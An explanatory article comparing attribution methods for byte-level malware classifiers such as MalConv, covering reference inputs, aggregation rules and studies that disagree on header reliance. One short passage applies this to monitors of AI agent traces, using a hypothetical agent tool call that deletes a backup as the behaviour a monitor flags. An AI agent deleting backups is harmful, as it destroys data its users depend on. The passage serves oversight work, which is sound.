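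The averaging step has a side effect. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, show that it can highlight places the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each local value by its own gradient:

$$M(i) = \sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial h_k(i)}\, h_k(i)$$

HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give very different maps under max pooling. In the earlier file of eight windows, one filter has the values 3.0, 2.9 and six times 0.1. If the score equals the maximum, the gradient is 1 in the top window and 0 elsewhere. HiResCAM therefore gives the top window 3.0 and all others 0, which is the sparse map from the MalConv paper. Grad-CAM multiplies every window's value by the average gradient of 1/8, so the top window gets 0.375 and the second copy gets 0.363, although a tiny change to that copy has no effect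 on the score. By Draelos and Carin's standard this is a mistake, but it shows the analyst the duplicate that HiResCAM's faithful map leaves blank.

HiResCAM's guarantee covers networks that end in a single fully connected layer. If the network applies average pooling just before that layer, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map. *Through the Static* (2025) applied HiResCAM to malware files converted to images.

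### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around the plateau by following the score all the way up from a reference input. Let $e$ be the embedded file and $e'$ the embedded reference. The method moves in a straight line from $e'$ to $e$ and accumulates the gradients on the way. For number $j$ of byte $i$:

$$IG_{ij} = (e_{ij} - e'_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

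Here $F$ is the classifier's score and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the file. In the plateau example, a reference of 0 gives the input an attribution of 1, which is the whole output.

That is no coincidence. The attributions always add up to the difference between the two scores, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_{i,j} IG_{ij} = F(e) - F(e')$$

A program approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the difference, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total with the difference and adding points if they don't match. Perasso and colleagues used 50 points for MalConv.

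Under max pooling, the gradient jumps wherever a different window becomes the maximum along the line. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the result for a network with maxima is the same as for smooth approximations of it, so the jumps don't undermine the method. The points on the line are a bigger concern, because the classifier was never trained on anything like them. For example, the eight numbers halfway between the padding symbol and the byte 77 don't represent any byte, and the classifier has to score thousands of such positions at once.

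### Choosing the reference input

Sundararajan and colleagues say a good reference scores close to zero and contains no signal of its own. The second condition matters because somebody could alter a malicious file until the classifier gave it zero, and a map made with that file as the reference would partly reflect the alterations. The researchers suggest plain black for images and all-zero word embeddings for text. All-zero embeddings match no real word, but they work because training tends to give unimportant words small values.

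Demetrio and colleagues looked for the equivalent of a black image for a one-megabyte version of MalConv. They considered a file filled with zero-valued bytes and an "empty" file made up only of symbol 256, which MalConv uses to pad short files. They chose the empty file because it produced no response, whereas MalConv scored the file of zeros as 20 percent malicious. If a program scores 95 percent, its attributions add up to 0.95 when measured against the empty file but only 0.75 when measured against the file of zeros, because the map leaves out the 0.20 that the file of zeros scores on its own.

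A worse drawback of an all-zero reference is that zero bytes in the file always get an attribution of zero, because the factor $(e_{ij} - e'_{ij})$ is zero wherever the file and its reference are equal. The zero checksum that Coull and Gardner's classifiers picked up would therefore score zero, however much it affected their output, and so would the zeros that typically fill the slack between sections. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in images, where a black reference prevents black pixels from ever counting as important.

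The empty file avoids that, but the map can't show the effect of anything past the end of the program, where the file and the reference both contain padding. If a classifier treats a file's shortness as evidence, the map will miss it. The empty file also differs from a real program at every byte of the program, including bytes that all programs share. Every Windows program starts with the letters "MZ", which can't help distinguish malware from benign software but can still receive credit because they aren't padding.

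Checking that the reference is neutral takes one forward pass. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for attribution methods on molecules, uses this check to justify its all-zero reference, for which all 14 of its networks predict no pattern. But different neutral references can still produce different maps. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, list studies in which different references led to very different maps.

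Morasso and colleagues also define "neutral" differently, as a point on the decision boundary, where the classifier scores both classes equally. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and picks the best one for each input. Under this definition the empty file is not neutral, because a score of zero is a confident "benign". If a file scores 0.95 and the threshold is 0.50, a reference at zero accounts for the whole 0.95, while a reference on the boundary accounts for the 0.45 above the threshold. A reviewer who asks why the file crossed the threshold might prefer the boundary. However, Morasso and colleagues tested the idea only on small synthetic problems, and a point on the boundary of a byte classifier might be the kind of doctored file that Sundararajan and colleagues warn against.

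Random noise could also serve as the reference. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) computed attributions for brain recordings against both a flat signal and random noise that had the same mean and variance as real recordings but not their patterns over time. Random bytes would work less well for programs, because packed code also looks like noise and the classifier may have learned to react to it.

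*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that each reference depends on an assumption about what it means for something to be missing. A missing byte can mean no file, a zero, or whatever another program has in that place, so a map should be labeled with the meaning its maker used.

### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP replaces the single reference with a whole collection of real inputs. Its core is a formula that Erion and colleagues call expected gradients:

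$$EG_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The program picks a random reference $x'$ from the collection $D$ and a random point on the line between the reference and the input, computes one gradient there, and repeats. The average of the results approximates the average integrated-gradients score over all the references, without computing a full integral for each. For byte classifiers, $x$ again stands for the embedded file.

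Coull and Gardner used a collection of 4,000 programs, half of them malicious, and 1,000 random draws per file. The average reference from such a collection scores around 50 percent if the classifier judges most of the programs correctly. The attributions then show how the file differs from a typical program in the collection. "MZ" gets a score of zero because every reference also starts with it. This mostly helps in the DOS header. At byte 1,100, one program may have code and another an icon, so the line between them passes through a blend of the two.

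The formula also gives every reference equal weight. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticises this and proposes weighting references by how well they suit the input. For a suspicious installer, that could mean giving more weight to references that are also installers.

### LIME, Shapley sampling and occlusion

Black-box methods divide the input into units, such as the file's regions or windows. They blank out some units, run the classifier, and infer each unit's importance from the scores.

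LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model around one prediction. It creates altered copies of the input with random units blanked, and describes each copy by a list $z$ with a 1 for every intact unit and a 0 for every blank one. Then it fits a linear model $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_r \phi_r z_r$ to the scores:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(F(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

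Here $x_z$ is the altered copy, $\pi(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. The coefficient $\phi_r$ is the attribution of unit $r$.

LIME's reliability depends heavily on the number of units. Warnecke and colleagues applied it to an Android detector that reads up to 520,000 instructions, treating every instruction as a unit and making 500 copies per app. When they repeated a run on the same app, the two runs shared only about two of their top 50 instructions. Such instability is expected when LIME estimates hundreds of thousands of coefficients from 500 scores. If the units are the eight windows of the example file, there are only 256 possible copies, so LIME could try them all.

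Black-box methods can also fail to produce an explanation. Few features make an app malicious, so blanking parts of a benign app rarely changes its label to malicious. If all the copies get the same label, the linear model has nothing to fit. Warnecke and colleagues estimated that this affects more than 65 percent of the apps for a second Android detector. Flagged inputs are easier to explain because blanking the right part often changes the label.

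Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players. Here the players are the $M$ units, and the payout is the score. Write $F(S)$ for the score when only the units in the set $S$ are intact, and $N$ for the set of all units. As Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, set out, unit $r$ gets its average contribution over all orders in which the units could join:

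$$\phi_r = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{r\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{r\}) - F(S)\big]$$

The exact calculation requires scoring all $2^M$ combinations, which is feasible for eight regions but not for 4,000 windows. Shapley sampling draws random orders instead. For each order, it starts from the reference, puts the units back one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. One order of 4,000 windows takes about 4,000 forward passes, and a stable average needs many orders.

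Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP gets there with fewer passes. It is LIME without the penalty $\Omega$ and with one particular set of weights:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of intact units. With eight units, a copy with one blank weighs 20 times as much as a copy with four. The weight becomes infinite for the intact input and the fully blank one, which forces the attributions to add up to the difference between them. LIME's usual weights offer no such guarantee.

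For a plain maximum, Lundberg and Lee give a faster algorithm that takes about $M^2$ steps. With a reference of zero everywhere, the eight-window example can be worked by hand. All eight windows split the first 0.1 of the maximum equally, the two copies split the next 2.8, and the higher-scoring copy gets the final 0.1. The copies end up with 1.51 and 1.41, and each background window with 0.01. Adding hundreds of background windows would barely change the copies' credit, unlike under mean or softmax pooling.

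Occlusion replaces one region $R$ with reference content and measures the fall in the score:

$$O_R = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } R \text{ replaced})$$

Occlusion takes one forward pass for the intact file and one for each region. That is little compute for eight regions, but for 4,000 windows Grad-CAM needs far less, and Selvaraju and colleagues found that the two methods produced very similar maps for an image of a cat and a dog. The replacement should be the same length as the original, because cutting bytes out would shift everything after them relative to the window boundaries. Choosing the replacement bytes raises the reference problem again. For their Android detector, Warnecke and colleagues used an instruction that does nothing, which at least leaves a sequence of valid instructions.

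| Method | Access | Work for one file |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Parameters | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Parameters | One forward and part of a backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Parameters | Usually 20 to 300 gradients |
| GradientSHAP | Parameters and a collection of files | One gradient per draw, for example 1,000 |
| LIME | Scores | One forward pass per copy, for example 500 |
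| Shapley sampling | Scores | One forward pass per unit for every random order |
| Occlusion | Scores | One forward pass per region |

Warnecke and colleagues timed four of the methods on the Android detector with long inputs. On an ordinary processor, computing a gradient took 0.011 seconds per app, integrated gradients 0.69, LIME 0.74 and Kernel SHAP 4.5. The LIME and Kernel SHAP times exclude making and scoring the altered copies.

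### The same maximum under four methods

The methods would disagree even with unlimited computing time, because they measure different things. An example is $f = \max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are one filter's values in two windows. In the flagged file, they are 3.0 and 2.9. In the reference, which is an ordinary program, they are 0 and 1. The output rises from 1 to 3, so there are 2.0 points of credit to divide between the two windows.

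| Method | Credit to $a$ | Credit to $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All | None |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| Shapley values | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Occlusion | 0.1 | 0 |

The gradient shows which window would affect the score if the current file changed slightly. Since $a$ is the larger value, only $a$ would affect it.

Integrated gradients show which window raised the score as the reference gradually turned into the file. At the point $\alpha$, $a$ has the value $3\alpha$ and $b$ has $1 + 1.9\alpha$, so $b$ is ahead until $\alpha = 0.909$. The credit for $b$ is 1.9 × 0.909 = 1.73, and the credit for $a$ is 3.0 × 0.091 = 0.27. The number of points affects the accuracy of these credits. With five points they add up to 2.12, which is 6 percent too much, while ten points give 2.01.

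The Shapley values average each window's contribution over the two possible orders. If $a$ joins first, it raises the output from 1 to 3 and $b$ then adds nothing. If $b$ joins first, it adds 1.9 and $a$ then adds 0.1. The averages are 1.05 for $a$ and 0.95 for $b$, which is the fairest account of how much each window could have contributed.

Occlusion measures how much the output changes when someone resets one window and leaves the rest alone. Resetting $a$ lowers the output by 0.1, and resetting $b$ changes nothing. The two credits add up to only 0.1 because, as in the earlier deletion test, the window that remains keeps the output from falling much.

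LIME's result here depends on how it weights the four combinations of intact and reset windows. If the weights are equal, it gives the Shapley values. If the weights are 1 for the intact file, 0.5 for each file with one window reset and 0.1 for the file with both reset, it gives 0.48 and 0.38. If it ignores the file with both windows reset, it matches occlusion.

The reference also changes the ranking. If both windows start from 0, then $a$ has the larger value along the whole path, and integrated gradients give it all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case with a minimum, where integrated gradients give all the credit to one input and Shapley values split it evenly. They call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". In a real network, the local values may not rise linearly even when the embedding does, so the window with the larger value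 can change along the path even when both windows start out empty.

### Rules for adding up the scores

A one-megabyte file has a million byte scores. Suppose a 1,000-byte header has a score of 0.004 per byte and a 100,000-byte code section has 0.00006 per byte.

| Rule | Header | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 6 |
| Mean per byte | 0.004 | 0.00006 |
| Share of the squared norm | 98% | 2% |

Summing the byte scores in each region ranks the code above the header. This suits integrated gradients because the regions' sums still add up to the change in the verdict. Demetrio and colleagues use these sums and divide each by the total of their absolute values to get percentages, here 40% for the header and 60% for the code. Averaging the byte scores instead ranks the header first, with a mean 67 times the code's. The mean shows where the evidence is densest, but a single-byte region can rank first.

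Perasso and colleagues square the scores before adding them. With $a_i$ for the score of byte $i$, region $R$ gets the share

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in R} a_i^2}{\sum_{i} a_i^2}$$

Squaring gives a few large scores more weight than many small ones. In the example, the squared scores add up to 0.016 for the header and 0.00036 for the code. Perasso and colleagues then rate a detector by subtracting the shares of the DOS header, the slack and the overlay, which should be irrelevant, from the share of the code. A positive result counts in the detector's favour. If the header in the example were one of these irrelevant regions, the result would be −0.96 with squared scores and +0.2 with plain sums, so whether the detector passed would depend only on whether the scores were squared.

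The squared share doesn't remove the effect of size, as Perasso and colleagues acknowledge. If all bytes had the same score, a section ten times as long would get ten times the share. It helps to print each region's share of the credit next to its share of the bytes. In the example, the header has 40 percent of the sum but 1 percent of the bytes, and an analyst can learn more from these two numbers together than from any one of the rules.

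The ranking also depends on where the analyst draws the region boundaries. If the analyst divides the code into 100 functions of 1,000 bytes, each function has a sum of 0.06 and the header ranks first with 4, even though the classifier and the byte scores are unchanged.

Sums can also hide evidence when positive and negative scores cancel out. If half of the code's 100,000 bytes had scores of +0.0001 and the other half −0.0001, the total would be zero, the same as if the code had no effect on the classifier's output. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* averages absolute values within each segment of a recording, which prevents the cancelling but loses the sign. Listing the positive and negative totals separately, here +5 and −5, preserves both the size and the sign of the evidence.

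Coull and Gardner define segments by the scores, merging neighbouring bytes whose scores have the same sign. They add up the scores in each segment and then check the disassembled program to see what the segment contains. This can isolate something as small as a checksum, whose score would be lost in a total for the whole header. But a negligible score can split a segment. For example, four bytes with the scores +0.02, +0.03, −0.001 and +0.04 make three segments because the third score is negative. A long stretch of tiny positive scores also becomes a single segment with a large sum. For images, the XRAI method takes its segments from the picture rather than from the scores, and *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) notes that adding up scores within these segments dampens outliers.

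An analyst can regroup integrated-gradients scores at any time, because a region's total is the same however the analyst adds it up. Occlusion scores can't be regrouped this way. In the maximum example, resetting $a$ alone lowers the score by 0.1 and resetting $b$ alone doesn't change it, but resetting both lowers it by 2.0. Shapley values also depend on the units chosen. Suppose three identical windows each have the value 3.0, with a reference of 0, and the score is their maximum. Each window gets 1.0. If two of them are in the same section and the method treats sections as units, that section gets 1.5, not 2.0. With occlusion and Shapley values, the analyst therefore has to choose the regions before computing the scores.

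### Units for text and agent traces

Anyone building a monitor that reads text has the same choice. The smallest unit is the token, and tokens can be grouped into sentences, conversation turns or tool calls. An agent's trace might contain a tool call of 20 tokens that deletes a backup, followed by a log of 5,000 tokens. If the call's tokens score 0.05 each and the log's tokens score 0.0004 each, the log's total score is twice the call's, but the call's mean score is 125 times the log's.

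Single tokens are often too small to interpret. Warnecke and colleagues examined a detector of security flaws in source code, where many of the highlighted tokens were semicolons, brackets and equals signs. Others were placeholders for numbers. An analyst who saw these beside the original code would think of two buffer sizes, 50 and 100, but the network never received those values. CrowdStrike's maps highlight substrings of a script. One highlighted substring was part of a much longer encoded string. The useful unit was the whole string, because the substring's meaning became clear only after decoding all of it, which revealed a malicious Windows program.

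Larger units are easier to read but harder to blank out cleanly. If a tool call is blanked out but its result is left in, the agent's next message may refer to a call that is missing from the trace. The monitor's score may then change because the trace no longer makes sense, rather than because the harmful part is gone. Blanking the call and its result together avoids this problem, but the reviewer then can't tell from the score which of the two caused the flag. A reviewer can score these pairs first, then score the sentences within the highest-scoring pair.

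## Where byte classifiers look, and whether pooling explains it

Studies of byte classifiers disagree about which region of a file supplies most of the evidence. The PE header came first in MalConv's own region count. Demetrio and colleagues also ranked the headers first in 2019, and Coull and Gardner, of the security company FireEye, attributed this to MalConv's architecture. In 2025 Perasso and colleagues measured both designs and found that most of the credit went to the code. The three teams used different methods to map credit to regions.

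| Study | Network and input | Files explained | Method and reference | From bytes to regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demetrio and colleagues | MalConv, first 1 MB | One header, plus a chart with no file count | Integrated gradients, empty file | Signed sums |
| Coull and Gardner | Five-layer network, first 100 KB | Six ransomware files | GradientSHAP, 4,000 programs | Sums over runs of bytes with the same sign |
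| Perasso and colleagues | Both designs, 1 MB and 100 KB | 420 | Integrated gradients, empty file | Squared scores |

### One header and one chart

Demetrio and colleagues explained the verdicts of a version of MalConv that the makers of EMBER, a public collection of Windows programs, had trained and released. Their evidence is two pictures. The first colours every byte in the header of one malicious program by its effect on the verdict. Some bytes of the DOS header push the verdict towards malware and others towards benign. The only parts of the DOS header that modern Windows uses are the letters "MZ" and the pointer to the PE header. According to the paper, the other bytes are the same in every Windows program, so they should not matter, and the network must have learned a spurious correlation.

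That conclusion doesn't follow. A byte with the same value in every file can't correlate with the label, and it can get credit on this map only because the empty reference has padding there. If the DOS bytes vary between files, they may carry information about the tools that built the program. Using real programs as the reference would help separate the two cases.

The second picture is a bar chart of the summed scores in each region. The COFF and optional headers contribute the most. The paper doesn't state how many files the chart covers. According to the abstract, the network did not learn "any meaningful characteristic" from the data and code sections, but according to the body, the code section has "a large impact" on the verdict. The chart supports the second description, since the code section contributes a lot, but it can't show whether the network learned anything meaningful from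 the code.

Perasso and colleagues also cite *Explaining AI for Malware Detection* (Bose, Barao and Liu, 2020), which analyzes MalConv's mechanisms, to support the view that the network uses irrelevant features that could make it less robust.

### The same design with the code in first place

As in the earlier set-up, Perasso and colleagues trained their MalConv on EMBER with a one-megabyte input and explained it using integrated gradients with an empty reference. They also explained a version of Coull and Gardner's network trained on EMBER. Half of their 420 files were malicious, with 30 from each of seven categories such as ransomware and keyloggers. The benign half came from the system folder of a fresh Windows 11 installation. The table gives each region's average share of the squared scores. The last column is the remainder, assuming the regions don't overlap.

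| Network and files | DOS header | Slack | Code | Overlay | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, malicious | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.33 |
| MalConv, benign | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Five-layer network, malicious | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Five-layer network, benign | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.09 |

The remainder includes the PE header, the section table, the data and the resources. The study has no separate figure for the PE header, which Demetrio and colleagues had ranked first. But because the header is part of the remainder, it has at most 0.33 of MalConv's squared scores in the malicious files, compared with 0.51 for the code. This reverses the earlier ranking, and pooling can't be the reason, because both teams used a single layer of filters followed by max pooling.

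The grouping rule is a more likely reason. Positive and negative scores within a region cancel when they are summed, but not if they are squared first. Suppose a 400-byte header scores +0.001 per byte, and a code section has 50,500 bytes at +0.0002 and 49,500 at −0.0002. The signed sums are 0.4 for the header and 0.2 for the code, so the header leads two to one. With squared scores, the code leads ten to one. Applying both rules to the same byte scores would show whether this happened in the real files. The two teams also explained different files, which could have changed the ranking.

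The code's share may include more than the program's own instructions. Many of the malicious files had no .text section, so Perasso and colleagues counted the first executable section as code. In a packed program, that section may contain compressed data or the unpacking routine.

The overall rating is the code's share minus the shares of the other three listed regions. Both detectors pass, with ratings of 0.2939 for MalConv and 0.2502 for the five-layer network. But the rating doesn't subtract the PE header's share, so a detector could depend heavily on header fields and still get a positive rating.

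The large slack shares in benign files are hard to interpret. Squaring removes the sign, so a share of 0.41 doesn't show whether slack pushed these files towards benign or towards malware. If a benign file and the empty file both score close to zero, the attributions nearly cancel out, and the shares divide up attributions that had little net effect on the verdict. The benign files all came from a single Windows installation, so their slack may reflect how Microsoft builds its software.

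Slack could still have a real effect, because it usually consists of zeros, which MalConv doesn't treat as neutral.

The zeros for overlay don't show that the networks ignore appended data. Overlay comes last in a file, and 283 of the 420 files were longer than the five-layer network's 100 KB input, so the network never received any overlay those files had. Truncation only partly explains MalConv's zero, because it affected just 100 files. The other 320 fit completely into MalConv's input, so a zero would require that their overlays got no credit or that they had no overlay.

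### Header features that analysts recognise

Coull and Gardner chose six files from the WannaCry, NotPetya and BadRabbit ransomware families, including loaders and encryptors. They report influential features along the whole length of the input, in "stark contrast" to MalConv.

Coull and Gardner's conference slides list the features with the largest scores in the WannaCry worm across three models with the same architecture. The contrast is weaker when these features are sorted by location.

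| Location | Features with large scores |
|---|---|
| Just before the PE header | The Rich header, a block of data from Microsoft's linker |
| PE header | A checksum of zero; a well-formed time stamp; no entry for a digital certificate |
| Section table | The names of sections; a data section over ten times larger in memory than on disk |
| Further into the file | Names of Windows functions for opening web addresses and creating services; the import and export tables of a second program inside the worm |

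Most of these features are in or beside the headers, so this architecture also depends on headers, at least for this worm. But an analyst can recognise these features, whereas Demetrio and colleagues saw no sense in the header bytes that MalConv responded to. The slides describe the disagreement more mildly than the paper does, saying only that the results "partly" contradict the earlier ones.

None of the features is a sequence of instructions. The first layer had filters for such sequences, including one for the "push" instructions that often come before a function call, but Coull and Gardner found no such features in the attributions for the final verdict. In the study by Perasso and colleagues, the same design gave the code a share of 0.55. The references may account for some of this difference, because code receives less credit just for being present when the reference programs also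 have code in that position. The two teams also trained the network on different data.

The Rich header shows that a network can use a region without decoding it. Microsoft's linker, the tool that assembles a finished program, adds this block and scrambles it with a key, so its contents look random. Coull and Gardner think the network detects the block from a fixed string beside it. The block's presence pushed the verdict towards benign, and they point out that much malware is built with other companies' tools, such as Delphi. Decoding the highlighted bytes would not help an analyst explain the verdict, because the network used only the block's presence.

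The Rich header and the zero checksum are shortcuts, because they have nothing to do with the harm malware does. But Coull and Gardner count them as successes, since experts use the same features in hand-built detectors. Demetrio and colleagues took the header's large share of the attribution as a sign that MalConv had learned the wrong thing. So the two teams disagree partly about which correlations a detector should use, and an attribution map can't resolve that part of the disagreement.

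### Depth, pooling and window boundaries

Coull and Gardner attribute MalConv's focus on headers to its single layer of filters and its global pooling. They credit their own network's features to its depth, its training data and the pooling steps between its layers. However, they didn't train a MalConv on their data for comparison, and they leave the relationship between architecture and features to future work.

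Global pooling is a weak explanation, because their design also ends in a global maximum, alongside a global mean. It has five layers before that step, compared with MalConv's one, and its filters are much shorter, covering 11 bytes in the first layer.

Depth could matter, because later layers can combine short patterns from different parts of the file. Coull and Gardner suggest that structures later in a file can shift, bringing unusual patterns close together, and that their network learned to recognise this. But detecting a zero checksum doesn't require depth. A typical header fits into one or two of MalConv's 500-byte windows, so a single filter can respond to several header fields at once.

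The position of MalConv's windows may favour the header more directly. The first window always starts at byte 0, where the DOS header begins, and the PE header often follows shortly after. The filters therefore receive many header fields at similar offsets across files, while a routine in the code can begin at any of the 500 positions in a window. A filter has separate weights for each position, so it would have to learn the same routine separately at each offset. The first layer of Coull and Gardner's network moves forward one byte at a time and doesn't have this problem.

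Max pooling could add to the header's advantage during training, because each filter is updated using only the position where it responds most strongly. A filter that happens to respond most strongly in the header early in training will next be updated on header bytes, and may come to specialise in headers. This mechanism is plausible, but none of the three studies tested it by varying the pooling rule.

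Perasso and colleagues provide the closest available comparison of the two architectures, because they used the same training collection, test files, attribution method and reference for both. In malicious files, the code's share was 0.51 with MalConv and 0.55 with the five-layer network. The gap would probably be larger if architecture had a large effect on how much a classifier relies on code.

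The comparison is inconclusive because the two networks also read different amounts of the file, which could hide an effect of depth or pooling. A 400-byte header makes up 0.4 percent of a 100 KB input but only 0.04 percent of a one-megabyte input. Truncation removes code, data and resources from the end of the file and normally leaves the header intact. Perasso and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for input length.

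### Different training with the same pooling

Coull and Gardner trained all three models with the same architecture, so architecture can't explain any difference between them. They tested the models on 16.55 million programs from the summer of 2018.

| Model | Training files | Malicious | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.27 million | 50% | 0.943 |
| Baseline | 15.62 million | 20% | 0.919 |
| Baseline with dropout | 15.62 million | 20% | 0.869 |

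Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training so it can't depend on a few features. Coull and Gardner recorded where the 100 highest first-layer values occurred in each of 4,000 programs. In malicious files, the small model's highest values were concentrated in the headers. The baseline model's were more spread out, and most of those in the model with dropout were outside the headers. In benign files, the locations changed much less between models.

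So a network's focus on headers can change while its pooling stays the same. But the small and baseline models also differ in the amount of data, the period it covers, the sampling and the proportion of malware. Only the step from the baseline to the model with dropout changed a single factor.

The locations also describe only the first layer's output. Four more layers come before the verdict, and they can suppress a high value or amplify a low one. The model with dropout had the most spread-out first-layer peaks, but in its attributions for the WannaCry worm, the malware evidence was concentrated in a few structures. In every model, most of the peaks came from one of the 96 filters, so the locations may largely show where that filter responds. The model with dropout also had the lowest F1, so a wider spread didn't make the detector better.

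Changing only the files can also move the highlights. *Classifying Packed Malware with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rietveldt, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, trained classifiers on programs converted to greyscale images. In early trials the classifiers focused disproportionately on debug sections, which hold information for programmers and are often missing from real malware. The final dataset therefore contained no debug sections.

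The dataset's makers had also removed the harmful code from the malware samples for safety, so the classifiers can't have used that code to tell malware families apart. When a packer obscured the main code section, the classifiers relied more on the sections it had left unchanged. The results show what training data can do to a classifier, but they don't measure the effect in MalConv, because these classifiers read images of whole files rather than raw bytes.

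### Real information in the header

A classifier may credit the header heavily simply because the header is informative. In *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas (2017) trained networks on only 328 bytes per program: the 64-byte DOS header and the 264 bytes from the start of the PE header. Their best network used neither windows nor pooling. The table compares it with an earlier model that used short byte sequences from the whole file. Both learned from the same files from an industry partner. The figures for the first two test sets are balanced accuracies, which weight the malicious and benign classes equally.

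| Test files | Header bytes only | Whole file |
|---|---|---|
| From the same industry partner | 83.7% | 94.5% |
| Public malware archive and Microsoft programs | 90.8% | 87.3% |
| Second malware archive (malware only) | 89.9% | 81.1% |

The header alone was enough for fairly good detection, and it worked better than the whole file on the two test sets from other sources. On files from the same source as the training data, the whole file was better by almost 11 points, so the rest of the file contains useful evidence that the header lacks. A good classifier should therefore use evidence from both the header and the rest of the file.

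Raff and colleagues also ranked header fields by their importance to a set of decision trees, which have no filters or pooling. The size of the certificate table came second. A size of zero means the program has no digital signature, the same feature that Coull and Gardner's network detected in the WannaCry worm. Two very different models use this field, which suggests its importance comes from the files. The top field was a flag that marks a program as a library. This flag doesn't indicate harm, and it probably helps because libraries are more common in one class than in the other.

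The header can also contain patterns that separate malware from benign files in only one collection. Raff and colleagues trained decision trees on header fields from malware in a public archive and benign files that came almost entirely from Microsoft Windows. One model was right on 99.5 percent of new files from the same sources but on only 71.5 percent of the industry partner's files. It had probably learned to recognise Microsoft's software rather than benign software in general. A faithful attribution map of this model would have marked the header, but a map of a model that had learned something more general could have marked the same fields.

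Ponte and colleagues suggest another reason to rely on headers, which is that headers change less over the years than code and data do. They use this to explain why some detectors that split a file into fixed-size chunks, and let the chunks vote, did well on newer programs. Their results offer little support for this, because only AvastConv's average F1 on newer programs improved with chunks, from 0.03 to 0.54. The average fell from 0.67 to 0.66 for Coull and Gardner's network, from 0.70 to 0.63 for NGramConv and from 0.52 to 0.45 for MalConv. A short header also usually falls within a single chunk, so voting wouldn't obviously give it more weight.

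### An experiment that varies only the pooling

To find out how pooling affects the highlights, a researcher would need to train copies of one network that differ only in the pooling rule, keeping the training files, embedding, filters, stride, depth and input length the same. Each rule would need several training runs from different random starting points, because chance could also move the highlights. Further experiments could vary the depth or stride while keeping the pooling rule fixed.

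The maps would also have to be comparable. They should be computed for every copy on the same test files, with benign programs from many companies and no file longer than the model's input length. The regions should cover the whole file, with the PE header as its own region. Reporting both signed and squared totals, with each region's share of the bytes, would show whether the ranking depends on the grouping rule.

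Even then, the maps could differ without the network having learned different features, because mean pooling spreads credit over more windows than max pooling does, even when the filters are identical. The researcher should also record every filter's values before pooling. Those values would show whether pooling changed what the filters learned to respond to, or only how the network combines their outputs.

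A second experiment could give every training file the same header, so that the header could no longer predict the label. The altered programs might not run, but the classifier only reads their bytes. The researcher would then test the trained network on files with their original headers. If the verdicts still depended strongly on the header, the architecture would be a likely cause, because the network could not have learned from the training data that headers predict labels.

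A test of pooling could build on the work of Ponte and colleagues, who trained 30 detectors on the same files with one graphics card and published their benchmark code. Two of their networks, NGramConv and AvastConv, read the same number of bytes and use different pooling rules. They also differ in depth, so even this pair would need new variants to isolate the effect of pooling.

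## Testing whether the classifier used the highlighted region

Attribution methods can contradict each other about the same verdict. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) applied five methods to one Android app that a classifier had flagged as malware. LIME treated the app's permission to read text messages as evidence of malware, while SHAP treated it as evidence against. The explanations from two of the other methods shared no features. An analyst can check such claims by changing the input and running the classifier again.

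### Removing regions and keeping them

The fill is the set of bytes that replaces a removed region. The test starts with a ranking of regions from an attribution map and has five steps.

1. Replace the top-ranked region with fill and record the new score. Then replace the top two, the top three and so on. If the map is faithful, the score should fall early.
2. Keep only the top-ranked regions and replace everything else. The score should stay high.
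3. Replace the lowest-ranked regions instead. The score should hardly move.
4. Replace random regions of the same total size, many times over. The top-ranked regions should lower the score clearly more than these do.
5. Repeat the steps with a second fill, such as random bytes instead of zeros.

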